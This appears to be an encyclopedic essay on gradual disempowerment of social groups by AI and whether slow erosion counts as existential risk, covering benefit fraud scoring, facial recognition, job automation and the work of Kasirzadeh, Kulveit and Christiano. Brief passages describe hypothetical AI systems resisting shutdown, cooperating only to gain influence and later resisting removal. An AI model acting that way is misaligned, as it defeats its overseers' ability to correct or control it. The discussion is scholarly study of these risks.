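# Gradual disempowerment of social groups by AI systems, and whether slow erosion counts as existential risk

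## What disempowerment and existential risk mean

Disempowerment is a lasting loss of the ability to influence the decisions and institutions that shape one's life. Governments, police forces and employers now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who receives benefits, to recognise faces in public and to do work that people used to do. Researchers disagree about whether these uses slowly disempower particular groups, such as benefit claimants, protesters or clerical workers. They also disagree about whether a loss of influence that happens over years, without any single disaster, counts as an existential risk, a term philosophers introduced for threats to the whole future of humanity.

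All these uses can apply to one person. For example, a 52-year-old payroll clerk in London might lose her job and claim Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age. She cannot wait for the first payment, so she asks for an advance, and a machine-learning model scores her request for fraud risk. This was the only machine-learning model that the Department for Work and Pensions ran at scale in live service in 2025, according to the ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*. The department's assessment, quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, found that the model is more likely to flag claimants aged 35 and over, although those flags are less likely to be right. The model flags the clerk's request, and she has to wait while an official reviews it.

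Some weeks later she joins a march. On her way, police cameras compare her face with a watchlist of about 17,000 people, find no match and discard the scan. London's Metropolitan Police first used live facial recognition at a protest in May 2026, at an anti-immigration march. They placed the cameras on the approaches, not the route (Reuters, *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*, 2026). Finally, suppose the firms that once hired payroll clerks now leave the work to AI and have stopped advertising the job.

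The benefit will probably arrive, and the scan of her face no longer exists, so a count of her lost income and privacy might be quite low. But she has learned to expect suspicion from the office she depends on. She may think twice about the next march, and no employer needs her skill enough to bargain with her. Each of the several ways she had of making an institution respond to her has become weaker.

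Evidence is needed to show whether real claimants, marchers and clerks react as she does. The official record also describes a narrower role for AI than the phrase "AI decides" suggests. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), Lilian Greenwood said on the department's behalf in October 2026 that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) described a trial in which a model selects claims for review and staff make all the decisions.

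### Disempowerment, participation and groups

A person can suffer an injury, and fail to win redress for it, without being disempowered. Facial recognition in London wrongly identified a community worker, who then joined civil liberties campaigners in challenging the police in the High Court. They lost in April 2026, Reuters reported, but the worker had still been able to name the wrong, find allies and make the police answer for it before a judge. Disempowerment would mean that such steps were no longer possible, or no longer worth the trouble, and that this lasted.

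Disempowerment also implies a loss of power that a group once had. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young observed in *Five Faces of Oppression* (2014, reprinting a 1990 chapter) that most people in advanced capitalist countries do not regularly take part in the decisions that govern their lives. She reserved the term "powerless" for those who must take orders and rarely have the right to give any. A group can be in that position for generations. AI may entrench such a group's powerlessness, but can disempower it only to the extent that it had some influence to lose. Showing that AI has disempowered a group therefore requires comparing the group's influence before and after.

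People exercise part of that influence through political participation, which includes voting, protesting, organising, speaking in public, claiming rights and dealing with officials. *Participation in America* (Verba and Nie, 1987), which draws on a national survey, counts contacting a public official for a personal goal as one of four kinds of participation, alongside voting, campaigning and communal activity. Later research added petitions, demonstrations and sit-ins. By this definition, a woman who disputes a benefit decision is taking part in politics, whether or not she would describe it that way, and she withdraws from politics if she gives up disputing.

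Work is another source of influence, and Young is more useful on this subject. Young used the term "marginals" for people whom the labour system "cannot or will not use", and thought marginalisation was perhaps the most dangerous form of oppression. Benefit payments do not end it. People who depend on a welfare bureaucracy are subject to its often arbitrary and invasive authority, and lose rights to privacy and choice that others keep. Even those who live comfortably remain outside the organised cooperation through which a society recognises what its members can do. The payroll clerk has both problems, because no firm needs her work and she therefore depends on benefits.

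It is not obvious what makes claimants or clerks a group. Young defines a social group as people whose practices or way of life set them apart from others and give them some affinity with one another. She distinguishes this from an association, such as a union, which people join, and from an aggregate, which is any collection of people who share an attribute, even eye colour. The philosopher George Sher, whom Young quotes as an opponent, argues that there are as many groups as there are combinations of people, so giving special attention to the visible ones is favouritism. Young replies that a group is defined by identity and a common history, not by shared attributes alone.

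This old dispute now matters in practice because scoring models sort people into aggregates. People over 35 who ask for an advance on their benefit share no way of life, have probably never met and do not know that the model flags them more often. They can lose influence one by one without anybody noticing a collective loss, and they have no organisation through which to object. But they could become a social group. Young pointed out that outsiders sometimes create a group by labelling and excluding people, who only slowly come to see themselves as its members.

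Discrimination is a separate concept, though it often accompanies disempowerment. The *Discrimination* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a generic definition, under which discrimination occurs when something disadvantages a person because of a trait they have. It can be direct, as when an employer fires a woman out of dislike for women, or indirect, as when a rule that doesn't mention race, such as a high-school diploma requirement, excludes more Black than white applicants. Many accounts add that the trait must mark a group that matters in social life. An earlier version of the entry gave race, religion and gender as examples.

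Discrimination and disempowerment can each occur without the other. A woman whose employer fires her because of her sex, but who easily finds a better-paid job, has suffered discrimination and kept her influence. If AI took over payroll work everywhere, payroll clerks of every race, sex and age would lose bargaining power together, and a lawyer might find no discrimination in it. So even a perfect bias audit cannot show whether a system disempowers people. The audits are also imperfect. Amnesty International said in evidence to a parliamentary committee, cited by Civil Service World, that the design of the department's data systems made it impossible to test the advances model for bias by race or gender.

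### Three routes, and what AI can do in late 2026

Automated decision-making is the use of software, from fixed rules to machine learning, to make or steer decisions about people. It could weaken a group if members find they cannot contest decisions and conclude that dealing with the state is pointless.

Surveillance works through anticipation. People who think that someone is watching may give up lawful speech or protest, which researchers call a chilling effect.

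Labour substitution is the use of machines to replace human work rather than to make workers more productive. People have some influence simply because firms and governments need them, and labour substitution threatens that influence.

Of the people AI might replace, it has gone furthest in replacing those who carry out surveillance. The Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3 million faces in the twelve months to September 2025, and 1.7 million in the first four months of 2026, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026). By November, Big Brother Watch (2026), a British campaign group, was objecting to a trial that gave 100 London officers handheld devices to scan faces. No human force could compare faces on that scale, though officers still decide whom to stop.

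Officials are harder to replace. South Africa came close when it used an automated system to vet applicants for a relief grant launched in 2020. The High Court found the vetting unconstitutional, and the government has appealed, according to the legal scholar Mark Gaffley in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). Elsewhere, software mostly advises officials. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers ignored middling scores, paid attention to very high and very low ones, and seldom changed a decision to fit the score. They did not object to the tool in principle, but they thought it relied too much on old records and had too little information about the family's circumstances. This is only one setting,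 and caseworkers with more cases and less time might defer to the scores more.

AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) now complete whole pieces of office and programming work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to more complex ones. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that AI could compete with people across nearly all mental work, leaving them much less to move on to.

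### What makes a risk existential

In a definition that writers on AI still cite, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) described an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development" (*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*). In the second case, people may survive but permanently lose most of what the future could have held. The outcome itself is called an existential catastrophe. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes three forms: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and a dystopia from which they never escape.

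Slow disempowerment is most directly relevant to dystopia, in which people go on living under arrangements they can no longer change. It could also contribute to collapse, if a weakened society breaks down. It has little to do with extinction, at least at first.

Whether a harm counts as an existential risk matters because of how much value the future could hold. Bostrom supposed that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, which makes room for at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of losing that future by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>-8</sup>, is then worth 10<sup>8</sup> lives in expected value (the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability). That is a hundred times the value of saving a million people. Bostrom states that the calculation assumes the value of lives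 adds up and a life counts the same whenever it occurs. Anyone who accepts these assumptions will rank an existential risk far above nearly every other harm, and so has a strong reason to care which harms qualify.

### Who loses, how fast, and for good?

Whether slow erosion counts as existential risk depends on three questions. One is whether the loss falls on a group or on humanity. Bostrom graded risks by scope and severity, and classed harm to "a distinct group" as local in scope, like harm to a single region. By his definition, an existential risk must affect all or almost all future generations, and its severity must be "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. The permanent ruin of one people would therefore be crushing but not existential. In an intermediate case, AI would concentrate power in a few hands, so nearly every group would lose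 influence while some people kept it. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this concern and add another, that AI systems could gain power at the expense of people in general.

Writers also disagree about whether an existential catastrophe must be sudden. Much of the early writing on AI and extinction imagined an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a system far more intelligent than people. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis. Everyday harms were treated as a separate issue. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had left Google to speak about the technology's dangers, told CNN that the concerns of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru were different and not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh disputes this separation and argues that smaller harms, including discrimination and surveillance, can build up to a catastrophe. Bostrom's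 definition does not require a sudden event, although Ord writes of a single decisive one.

Harms also differ in permanence, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses to separate catastrophic risks from existential ones. A catastrophic risk affects roughly a tenth of the world's population or more but allows recovery, while an existential risk does not. The paper classifies authoritarian surveillance of hundreds of millions of people as catastrophic, and a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential. Both might use identical cameras, so the distinction depends on whether people can ever remove the government, which is difficult to know in advance. The South African ruling, which a think tank and a grassroots movement won against their own government, is modest evidence that groups can still push back.

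Four positions answer these questions differently.

| Position | Who loses? | How fast? | Can the loss be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulative hypothesis: small harms add up to a collapse | Humanity | Slowly, until a trigger brings a sudden collapse | Not after the collapse |
| Gradual disempowerment: losing influence is itself the catastrophe | Humanity | Slowly, with no sudden collapse needed | In effect, no |
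| Harm to one group can be existential for that group | A particular group | Slowly or quickly | Not for the group, even if humanity thrives |
| Slow erosion is grave but not existential | Particular groups, perhaps large ones | Slowly | Often yes; where not, humanity still keeps its potential |

Kasirzadeh argues for the accumulative hypothesis, and Kulveit and colleagues argue for the thesis of gradual disempowerment. Both arguments concern humanity as a whole, so neither is enough to establish what happens to benefit claimants or payroll clerks, though harm to such groups may be an early stage of what both arguments describe. People who hold the last two positions can agree on every fact about a group, including that its loss is permanent, and still disagree about whether to call that loss "existential".

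## The view that small harms add up to a collapse

Writers usually separate existential risks from everyday AI harms by how many people a harm reaches and whether society can recover from it. Kasirzadeh objects that they seldom ask how everyday harms could lead to existential risks.

Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is the standard example of the decisive hypothesis, in which the catastrophe is abrupt. It is an imaginary superintelligent system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It seizes resources to make paperclips and might kill people to stop them from switching it off, though it has no malice towards them.

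According to the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience (its ability to absorb a shock and recover) "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total can change the climate irreversibly. Evidence that AI does harm is therefore not enough to establish the hypothesis, which also requires that the harms weaken society as a whole, that a shock then bring it down, and that people never manage to rebuild it.

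### How a small failure spreads

Kasirzadeh borrows from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a connected whole affect one another, and follows a failure through four stages:

- **Perturbation.** Something small goes wrong, such as a software bug in one AI model.
- **Propagation.** The effects travel through a network. In financial markets, for instance, a small trading error can set off a chain of automated responses.
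- **Compounding.** The effects grow as they travel. An error in one model's output becomes larger when other models build on it.
- **Transition at a threshold.** A system that has absorbed many shocks suddenly changes state, as a glass shatters under rising pressure. A slight shift in a model's behaviour might then disrupt a whole network that would once have tolerated it.

Effects can also feed back into their causes. In Kasirzadeh's political example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions.

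Engineers have good evidence for such cascades in power grids, but it is less clear that politics works the same way. Engineers can calculate which power line will overload when another fails because each line has a known capacity, whereas nobody can do this for a parliament or for public trust.

In the decisive pathway, one superintelligent system causes a disruption that reaches every important part of society and accelerates unchecked. In the accumulative pathway, many AI systems, none of which has to be superintelligent, cause local disruptions that each affect only the sectors connected to them. The damage builds as these disruptions interact and society gradually loses its ability to correct itself.

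### The "perfect storm" of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

By 2040, in this scenario, personalised propaganda and convincing fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have hijacked household devices and joined them into AI-powered networks that attack power grids and communications. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies have adopted forms of surveillance once associated with authoritarian states, and people censor themselves because they might be watched. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments have tried to introduce a universal basic income, but political constraints and companies'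 resistance to the taxes needed to fund it have kept it inadequate. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. AI systems also single out some people for unwarranted scrutiny, which worsens existing inequalities.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity. Already unstable financial markets collapse. Protests and riots follow, and distrust from years of disinformation hampers efforts to restore order. Errors in AI systems that used to be minor now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

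In Kasirzadeh's scenario, society fails to recover because the things it would use to recover, such as markets, communications, public trust and help from abroad, have all broken down together. But she does not show that they would stay broken. She writes that recovery would be "extremely challenging" and that there is a "potential for irreversible collapse". Both claims are weaker than the hypothesis, in which the collapse is unrecoverable.

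### Two objections

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without causing human extinction or permanent ruin. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any past civilisation. COVID-19, for example, began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide.

This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. The pandemic doesn't help to show permanence, since most economies and supply chains recovered from it. Kasirzadeh could better reply that when a past civilisation collapsed, people elsewhere carried on and could later trade with the ruined region or resettle it, whereas a global collapse would leave nobody outside to help. Even so, the survivors would have to fail every time they tried to rebuild, perhaps over thousands of years. A nuclear or biological war at the end of the scenario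 might prevent them from ever recovering, but then the weapons would explain the permanence better than the slow harms would. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in Kasirzadeh's account only makes matters worse, though Kasirzadeh's diagram of the process includes temporary recoveries.

The other objection is that the model is too complex to be useful, because nobody could track or predict how so many small disruptions combine. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is an advantage, since it reflects how AI affects society and helps regulators see what to monitor. She proposes that separate bodies watch each sector for signs of strain and share their data, much as financial regulators do. She recommends central controls like those on nuclear weapons for decisive risks.

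However, regulators would need to know how much strain is dangerous, and Kasirzadeh does not specify the thresholds. In a note, she suggests setting them using risk assessments, historical precedents, expert opinion and regular monitoring, but she does not attempt it. Without thresholds, the hypothesis is difficult to refute, because a society that absorbs ten years of AI harms without collapsing may be resilient or may not have reached the threshold yet. She concludes that there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, and she gives no probability for either.

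She also mentions a weaker reading, "accumulative AI catastrophic risk", without developing it. Presumably the collapse would be terrible but not necessarily permanent. The historical objection would not defeat this version, since past civilisations did collapse. But this version would not have the special priority that Bostrom's calculation gives to existential risks, because a society that recovers keeps most of its future.

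### Does the collapse need groups to lose power?

The London payroll clerk has experienced mild versions of three of the MISTER harms: the police scanned her face, AI took over her kind of work, and a model flagged her for possible fraud. But much of the scenario would unfold the same way even if she and people like her had kept all their influence.

| Harm | Its part in the collapse | Must a group lose power first? |
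|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Creates distrust that hampers efforts to restore order | No. Propaganda can also inflame groups that are politically active |
| Insecurity | Makes the attack on the grids possible | No |
| Surveillance and erosion of trust | Lost trust weakens the response; surveillance has no specific part | Partly. Surveillance keeps growing only if citizens fail to stop it |
| Economic destabilisation | Fragile markets crash and unrest follows | Partly. Unstable trading does not require it, but mass unemployment without adequate support probably does |
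| Rights infringement | No specific part | Yes, if the people singled out cannot defend their rights |

The loss of political power matters most in the economic part of the scenario. If displaced workers had kept enough influence to force through the taxes for a basic income, the economy might have been less fragile when the attack came. Other writers give this route more weight. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) applies the accumulative hypothesis to employment and argues that declining shared prosperity could fuel polarisation and instability. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control in almost the same terms as Kasirzadeh, but it maps a path centred on what happens to workers, from their displacement to people being unable to afford basic necessities.

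Surveillance and profiling, which fall most heavily on particular groups, contribute least to the collapse once the power goes out. Kasirzadeh lists rights infringements among the converging harms, but no step in the sequence depends on them. A minority that the police have watched and profiled for years might plausibly ignore emergency instructions, which would make the crisis harder to manage. Someone would still have to show that such distrust could tip a whole society into collapse.

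### Does the trigger do most of the work?

Kasirzadeh argues that once social systems are fragile enough, "a modest perturbation" could start the cascade. But the attack in her scenario takes down the power grids of three continents, which would be a disaster for any society, however healthy. Grids can also fail without social decay. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) cites research in which isolated failures in highly interdependent smart grids spread until the entire system collapses.

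Kasirzadeh could answer that the attack itself results from accumulation, since the criminal networks behind such attacks grew more dangerous over many years. That is fair, but it describes the growth of only one harm, insecurity. The other harms matter only if they explain why society cannot recover. The scenario doesn't establish this, because it includes only a society weakened by years of AI harms. It would also need to include a society without those harms that recovers from the same attack.

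A smaller trigger would better test the role of accumulated harms. Kasirzadeh cites the major 2003 blackouts in North America and Europe as an example of a cascade. Most of the power came back within days, and society carried on. If a blackout of that size brought down civilisation in 2040, the accumulated harms would have to be the reason.

### AI as a factor in other catastrophes

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), published two years before Kasirzadeh's paper, makes a more modest connection between everyday AI harms and existential risk. It uses Ord's concept of an existential risk factor, which is something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or reduces people's ability to respond to one, even if it isn't an existential risk itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, because it might lead the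 countries involved to use nuclear or biological weapons.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that existing AI systems can already act as risk factors. For example, social media algorithms that promote misinformation could reduce public trust during a pandemic, so that fewer people accept quarantine or vaccination. AI would then have made a catastrophe caused by the virus more likely. This claim is easier to defend than Kasirzadeh's because it only requires showing that social decay makes some other danger worse, not that social decay could ruin civilisation permanently.

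Their ranking of these effects gives little support to the idea that disempowerment of groups is a large part of existential risk. They find that AI's effect on relations between states, through arms races and war, is relevant to five of the six sources of risk they consider. Its effect on relations between states and citizens, which they discuss mainly in terms of surveillance, is relevant to only one, a stable repressive regime. They therefore judge this second effect "of less concern", although they think such a regime would itself be an existential catastrophe.

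The ranking is rough because it counts the connections in a diagram without estimating their strength, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call their conclusions highly uncertain. They leave cybersecurity out of their primary risk factors and consider it only through its effects on relations between states, whereas a cyberattack is the trigger in MISTER. AI systems were much worse at hacking in 2022 than they are now, so that part of their assessment may be out of date.

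### Why there might be no warning

One hope is that a serious AI accident would alarm people enough to make governments act in time. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) defend a version of this idea in which policymakers prepare to use an accident to win support for a ban on AI development. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2025) agrees that this could work for decisive risks but doubts that it would work for some accumulative ones.

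Vredenburgh's example is a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so early failures did little damage and regulators saw no reason to tighten the rules. The system coped with shocks until reserves fell below a tipping point. After the crisis, central banks used stress tests more, to estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh thinks researchers should develop ways to measure how vulnerable social systems are to AI.

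The banking case is better evidence for the accumulative hypothesis than the MISTER scenario because it actually happened. A slow loss of resilience went unnoticed and then turned a shock into a general crisis. But the crisis was not permanent. Governments and central banks were still strong enough to rescue the banks, whereas in Kasirzadeh's scenario the rescuers are failing too.

Vredenburgh also doubts that the precautionary principle would help. Roughly, under this principle, decision-makers should avoid policies that are sufficiently likely to cause very serious harm. But each new use of AI adds very little risk. A benefits office that adopts one more scoring model can truthfully say that this model will not bring down society. Whether the principle requires caution depends on whether officials assess the systems separately or together, and the principle does not specify which.

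Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a description of politics, but they think an ideal decision-maker could still apply the principle. AI becomes harder to remove as society comes to depend on it, so this year's choices make future harm more likely, and the decision-maker should count that added risk too. At some point the total risk will exceed the limit, even if nobody can tell exactly when. They also point out that AI systems might accumulate power gradually and then destroy humanity all at once.

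### Attempts to model and measure it

Kasirzadeh called for computer simulations of the hypothesis. Nobody appears to have simulated all of it, but researchers have modelled parts.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model the loss of human skills. This is not one of the MISTER harms, though Grey and Segerie include "enfeeblement" in their list of accumulative risks. In the model, *H* is human capability, from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of work that people delegate to AI. Capability changes according to this equation:

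d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

The part before the minus sign represents learning. People learn only from the work they still do themselves, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The part after it represents forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. In a second equation, delegation grows when AI is more capable than people and when others are delegating.

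In the simulations, human capability stays above 0.80 as long as AI capability is below 0.80 on the same scale. Human capability then drops to 0.16 when AI capability reaches 0.90, and to less than 0.05 at 0.95. Switching the AI off does not reverse the loss on any practical timescale, because people who have almost no skill left relearn it extremely slowly.

That near-permanence depends heavily on ε, which represents how well people can relearn a skill from nothing. Park and colleagues set it at 0.01. A society that kept good teachers and textbooks might have a much higher ε and recover sooner.

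The evidence for a sudden drop is also weak. The model closely matches mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, but the technology in that test was the internet, not AI. Park and colleagues also place the education data far from the threshold where they expect a collapse, so the match supports a gradual decline more than a collapse. By their measure, GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023, just above their estimated threshold of about 0.85. If they are right, severe skill loss should become visible in the occupations that delegate most to AI.

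*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) contains a related model in which AI assistance replaces people's own exploration. In this model too, once capability falls below a minimum level, it keeps falling, even though a stable, highly capable state is still possible in principle.

*Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, by a team in the 2026 AISC research programme, also models society's response. In the model, harm from AI causes public grievance, which leads to regulation, which slows AI development. In a simplified version, growth in AI levels off only if society turns concern into limits faster than AI accelerates. The team have not yet tested how much their results depend on the numbers they chose, and they value the model mainly for making their assumptions explicit.

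The team include industry lobbying, which obstructs regulation, but they do not model separate social groups. A loss of influence among the people AI harms could have a similar effect. If benefit claimants and displaced workers cannot get officials to listen, their grievances will do little to slow the systems that harm them. This may be the most plausible way to fit disempowered groups into the accumulative hypothesis, because their loss of influence would make other harms harder to stop, even if it did little to cause the collapse directly.

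Society's resilience is harder to measure than to model. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) treats resilience as always relative to a particular threat, and covers only AI agents so that it can define measurable indicators. A society might cope well with cyberattacks and badly with mass unemployment, so Kasirzadeh's threshold may not correspond to a single level of resilience.

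Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, use the term "accumulative AI risk" more broadly, for harms that develop through repeated use of AI, whether or not they end in collapse. They explain that such harms are easy to miss because no single event draws attention to them, other causes operate at the same time, and researchers have to decide what to measure and for how long. An average can also hide serious harm to a small part of the population, while poorly designed comparisons between subgroups can produce false findings.

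## The view that losing influence is itself the catastrophe

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, nothing irreversible happens until civilisation breaks down. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future without a breakdown. Shops stay open, governments keep governing and people may be richer than today, but they have permanently lost any real say in what happens. On this view, that loss is itself the existential catastrophe, whatever follows. Kulveit and colleagues named the process gradual disempowerment in January 2025 and presented the argument that July at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

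### Six claims

AI researchers call a system "aligned" if it does what people want. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to whole economies and governments as well as to software. Their argument has six steps, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours summarises in its profile *Gradual disempowerment* roughly as follows:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments serve human interests fairly well at present.
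2. Several things keep them that way, including votes, consumer spending and the systems' reliance on human work and thought.
3. Systems that rely less on people and more on AI will serve human interests less well.
4. AI may pursue a system's existing goals more ruthlessly than people did, which makes the problem worse.
5. When one system stops serving people, others become more likely to follow.
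6. People could therefore lose their influence permanently and, in the extreme case, die out.

The chain also assumes that AI keeps improving until it can do nearly everything people do. Jedlička finds this assumption in gradual accounts generally.

The second step contains the most original idea, a distinction between explicit and implicit influence. A customer who stops buying from a coffee chain because of how it treats farmers is using explicit influence, since they are trying to change what the chain does. But the chain also needs people to pick, roast and serve the coffee, so it has to offer them pay and conditions they will accept, even if none of them ever complains. Kulveit and colleagues call this implicit influence, and people seldom notice it because they have never lived without it.

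Explicit influence often depends on implicit influence. Baristas can strike for higher pay because the shop can't open without them. If machines made the coffee, the baristas could still picket, but the shop would stay open. They could also boycott it, though without wages they would have little money to withhold.

### The economy, culture and the state

Firms need workers to make things and customers with money to buy them, but competition pushes firms to replace the workers anyway. A firm that pays people while its rivals use cheaper AI will lose business. In an illustration from 80,000 Hours, a financial firm adopts AI trading systems that beat human traders, and its competitors copy it. None of the firms feels disempowered, because the AI is making them money. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI systems, and the share price falls because the systems had the better strategy.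 *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out that the shift could begin before AI can do whole jobs alone, since people will probably first compete against teams that combine people and AI.

Culture has also depended on people, because beliefs and customs need living people to carry them. A creed that left its followers unable to work or raise children would usually die out with them. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who researches how AI could concentrate power, is sceptical of much of the argument but thinks this point is a great one. Once AI does the work, a culture could damage its followers and still spread. Media companies have a commercial reason to use AI, because it can produce content that is cheaper and harder to stop watching.

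States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Duvenaud, one of the paper's six authors, defended the argument in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded in August 2025. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He also attributes democracy to this need, a claim that rests on how people won the vote and how oil-rich states treat their citizens. AI could end the need while seeming to improve government. Duvenaud expects politicians who rely on AI advisers to represent voters better in the short run, so voters would have little reason to object while objecting was still easy.

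Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet even their basic needs.

| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live comfortably but control a tiny share of wealth and investment | People cannot afford food, land or energy |
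| Culture | People keep their own art and customs, which have little effect on the culture around them | The dominant culture spreads beliefs and habits that do people serious harm |
| State | People still vote and receive services, but their votes change little | The state neglects or represses people, who have no means of protecting themselves |

Duvenaud thinks relative disempowerment could last a long time and feel pleasant, with people living in luxury apartments while the machine economy kept doubling. The danger would come when some basic resource, perhaps land or power, became scarce. A family that wanted to keep its one acre would then compete with AI systems that could use the land far more productively, and the government might see the family as selfish. This step depends on property rights failing, since a family with secure title could refuse to sell. Duvenaud concedes that this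 is "one of the fuzzier parts of this whole story" and that people might keep a small income from the machine economy forever.

### Why one system might not rescue another

People often use one system to repair another. When factories poison a river, journalists report it and voters elect a government that makes the owners stop. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would work against gradual disempowerment, because companies that profit from AI could use their money to influence both politicians and public opinion. Weaker rules would then increase their profits, giving them more money to spend on influence. A public used to AI friends and AI news might see little wrong with this.

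The London payroll clerk could vote for a party that promised to save office jobs. Duvenaud expects voters to elect such parties and be disappointed, because no government could slow automation much without falling behind its rivals. He fears that competition will force every party to do roughly the same thing, not that one party will seize power and keep it.

He also expects governments to restrict protest. He argues that a state can tolerate people blocking roads when most of them have to be at work the next morning, but might collapse if 30% or 40% of the population had time to do it every day. Wiblin pointed out a tension in the idea that people would lose political power because they had become such effective activists. Duvenaud accepted that description and added that governments now have to let people move about freely so that they can work, but that this reason for tolerance would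 also disappear.

The links between the three systems can spread gains in influence as well as losses. Labour movements, for example, once used strikes to win votes, then used votes to win better pay and conditions. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that those movements succeeded because employers and armies needed their members. If so, the danger from mutual reinforcement depends on people first losing their implicit influence. Until then, reinforcement can work in their favour.

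None of this requires a hostile AI, and it could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. Nobody would need to make a bad decision on purpose either. Because humanity has no central authority, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's loss of control as the sum of many local and often sensible decisions to delegate to AI.

The argument still needs a reason why the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people must lose meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. Competition is one obstacle to restoring it, because any country or company that took decisions back from AI would fall behind those that didn't. It could reverse course safely only if its main rivals did so at the same time. Coordinating this would be very difficult, though countries have sometimes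 agreed to limit weapons that each of them wanted.

### Christiano's earlier account

Much of this picture is older than the 2025 paper. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted that AI would make people far better at achieving goals they can measure than goals they can't. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try thousands of messages and keep those that work. Trial and error is little use for helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants.

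As AI widened this gap, the measures would stop reflecting what people care about. Christiano's example of law enforcement is relevant to the concerns of groups that the police watch. Police forces would first reduce complaints and make people feel safer. Eventually they would get the same figures by hiding their failures, suppressing complaints, and coercing and manipulating citizens. People who could not get a complaint recorded would then be missing from the statistics meant to protect them.

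Christiano called this gradual loss of influence "going out with a whimper". There might be no moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for a while. Some countries might try to slow down, but they would fall behind economically and militarily.

The second half of the essay is closer to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. Some AI systems might behave well only because good behaviour brings them influence. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack could then set off a chain of failures in which those systems stopped cooperating. Christiano explains better than Kasirzadeh why people could not recover. In his account, powerful AI systems would remain afterwards and resist removal. In a comment on the essay, Carl Shulman complained that its wording led readers to overlook the force involved. If armies are robotic by then, even a united population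 could not win back control.

On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Christiano compared mass delegation to hiring 100 billion employees. Their employers would have no other workforce, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to fire them.

However, Christiano described what happens if researchers fail to make AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Kulveit and colleagues claim that people could lose their influence even if researchers succeed. Christiano's essay therefore supports their picture of a slow decline, but not their most distinctive claim.

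### Two mechanisms proposed in 2026

Kulveit and colleagues say little about how officials would lose actual power while keeping their formal power. Two papers from 2026 each suggest a way this could happen.

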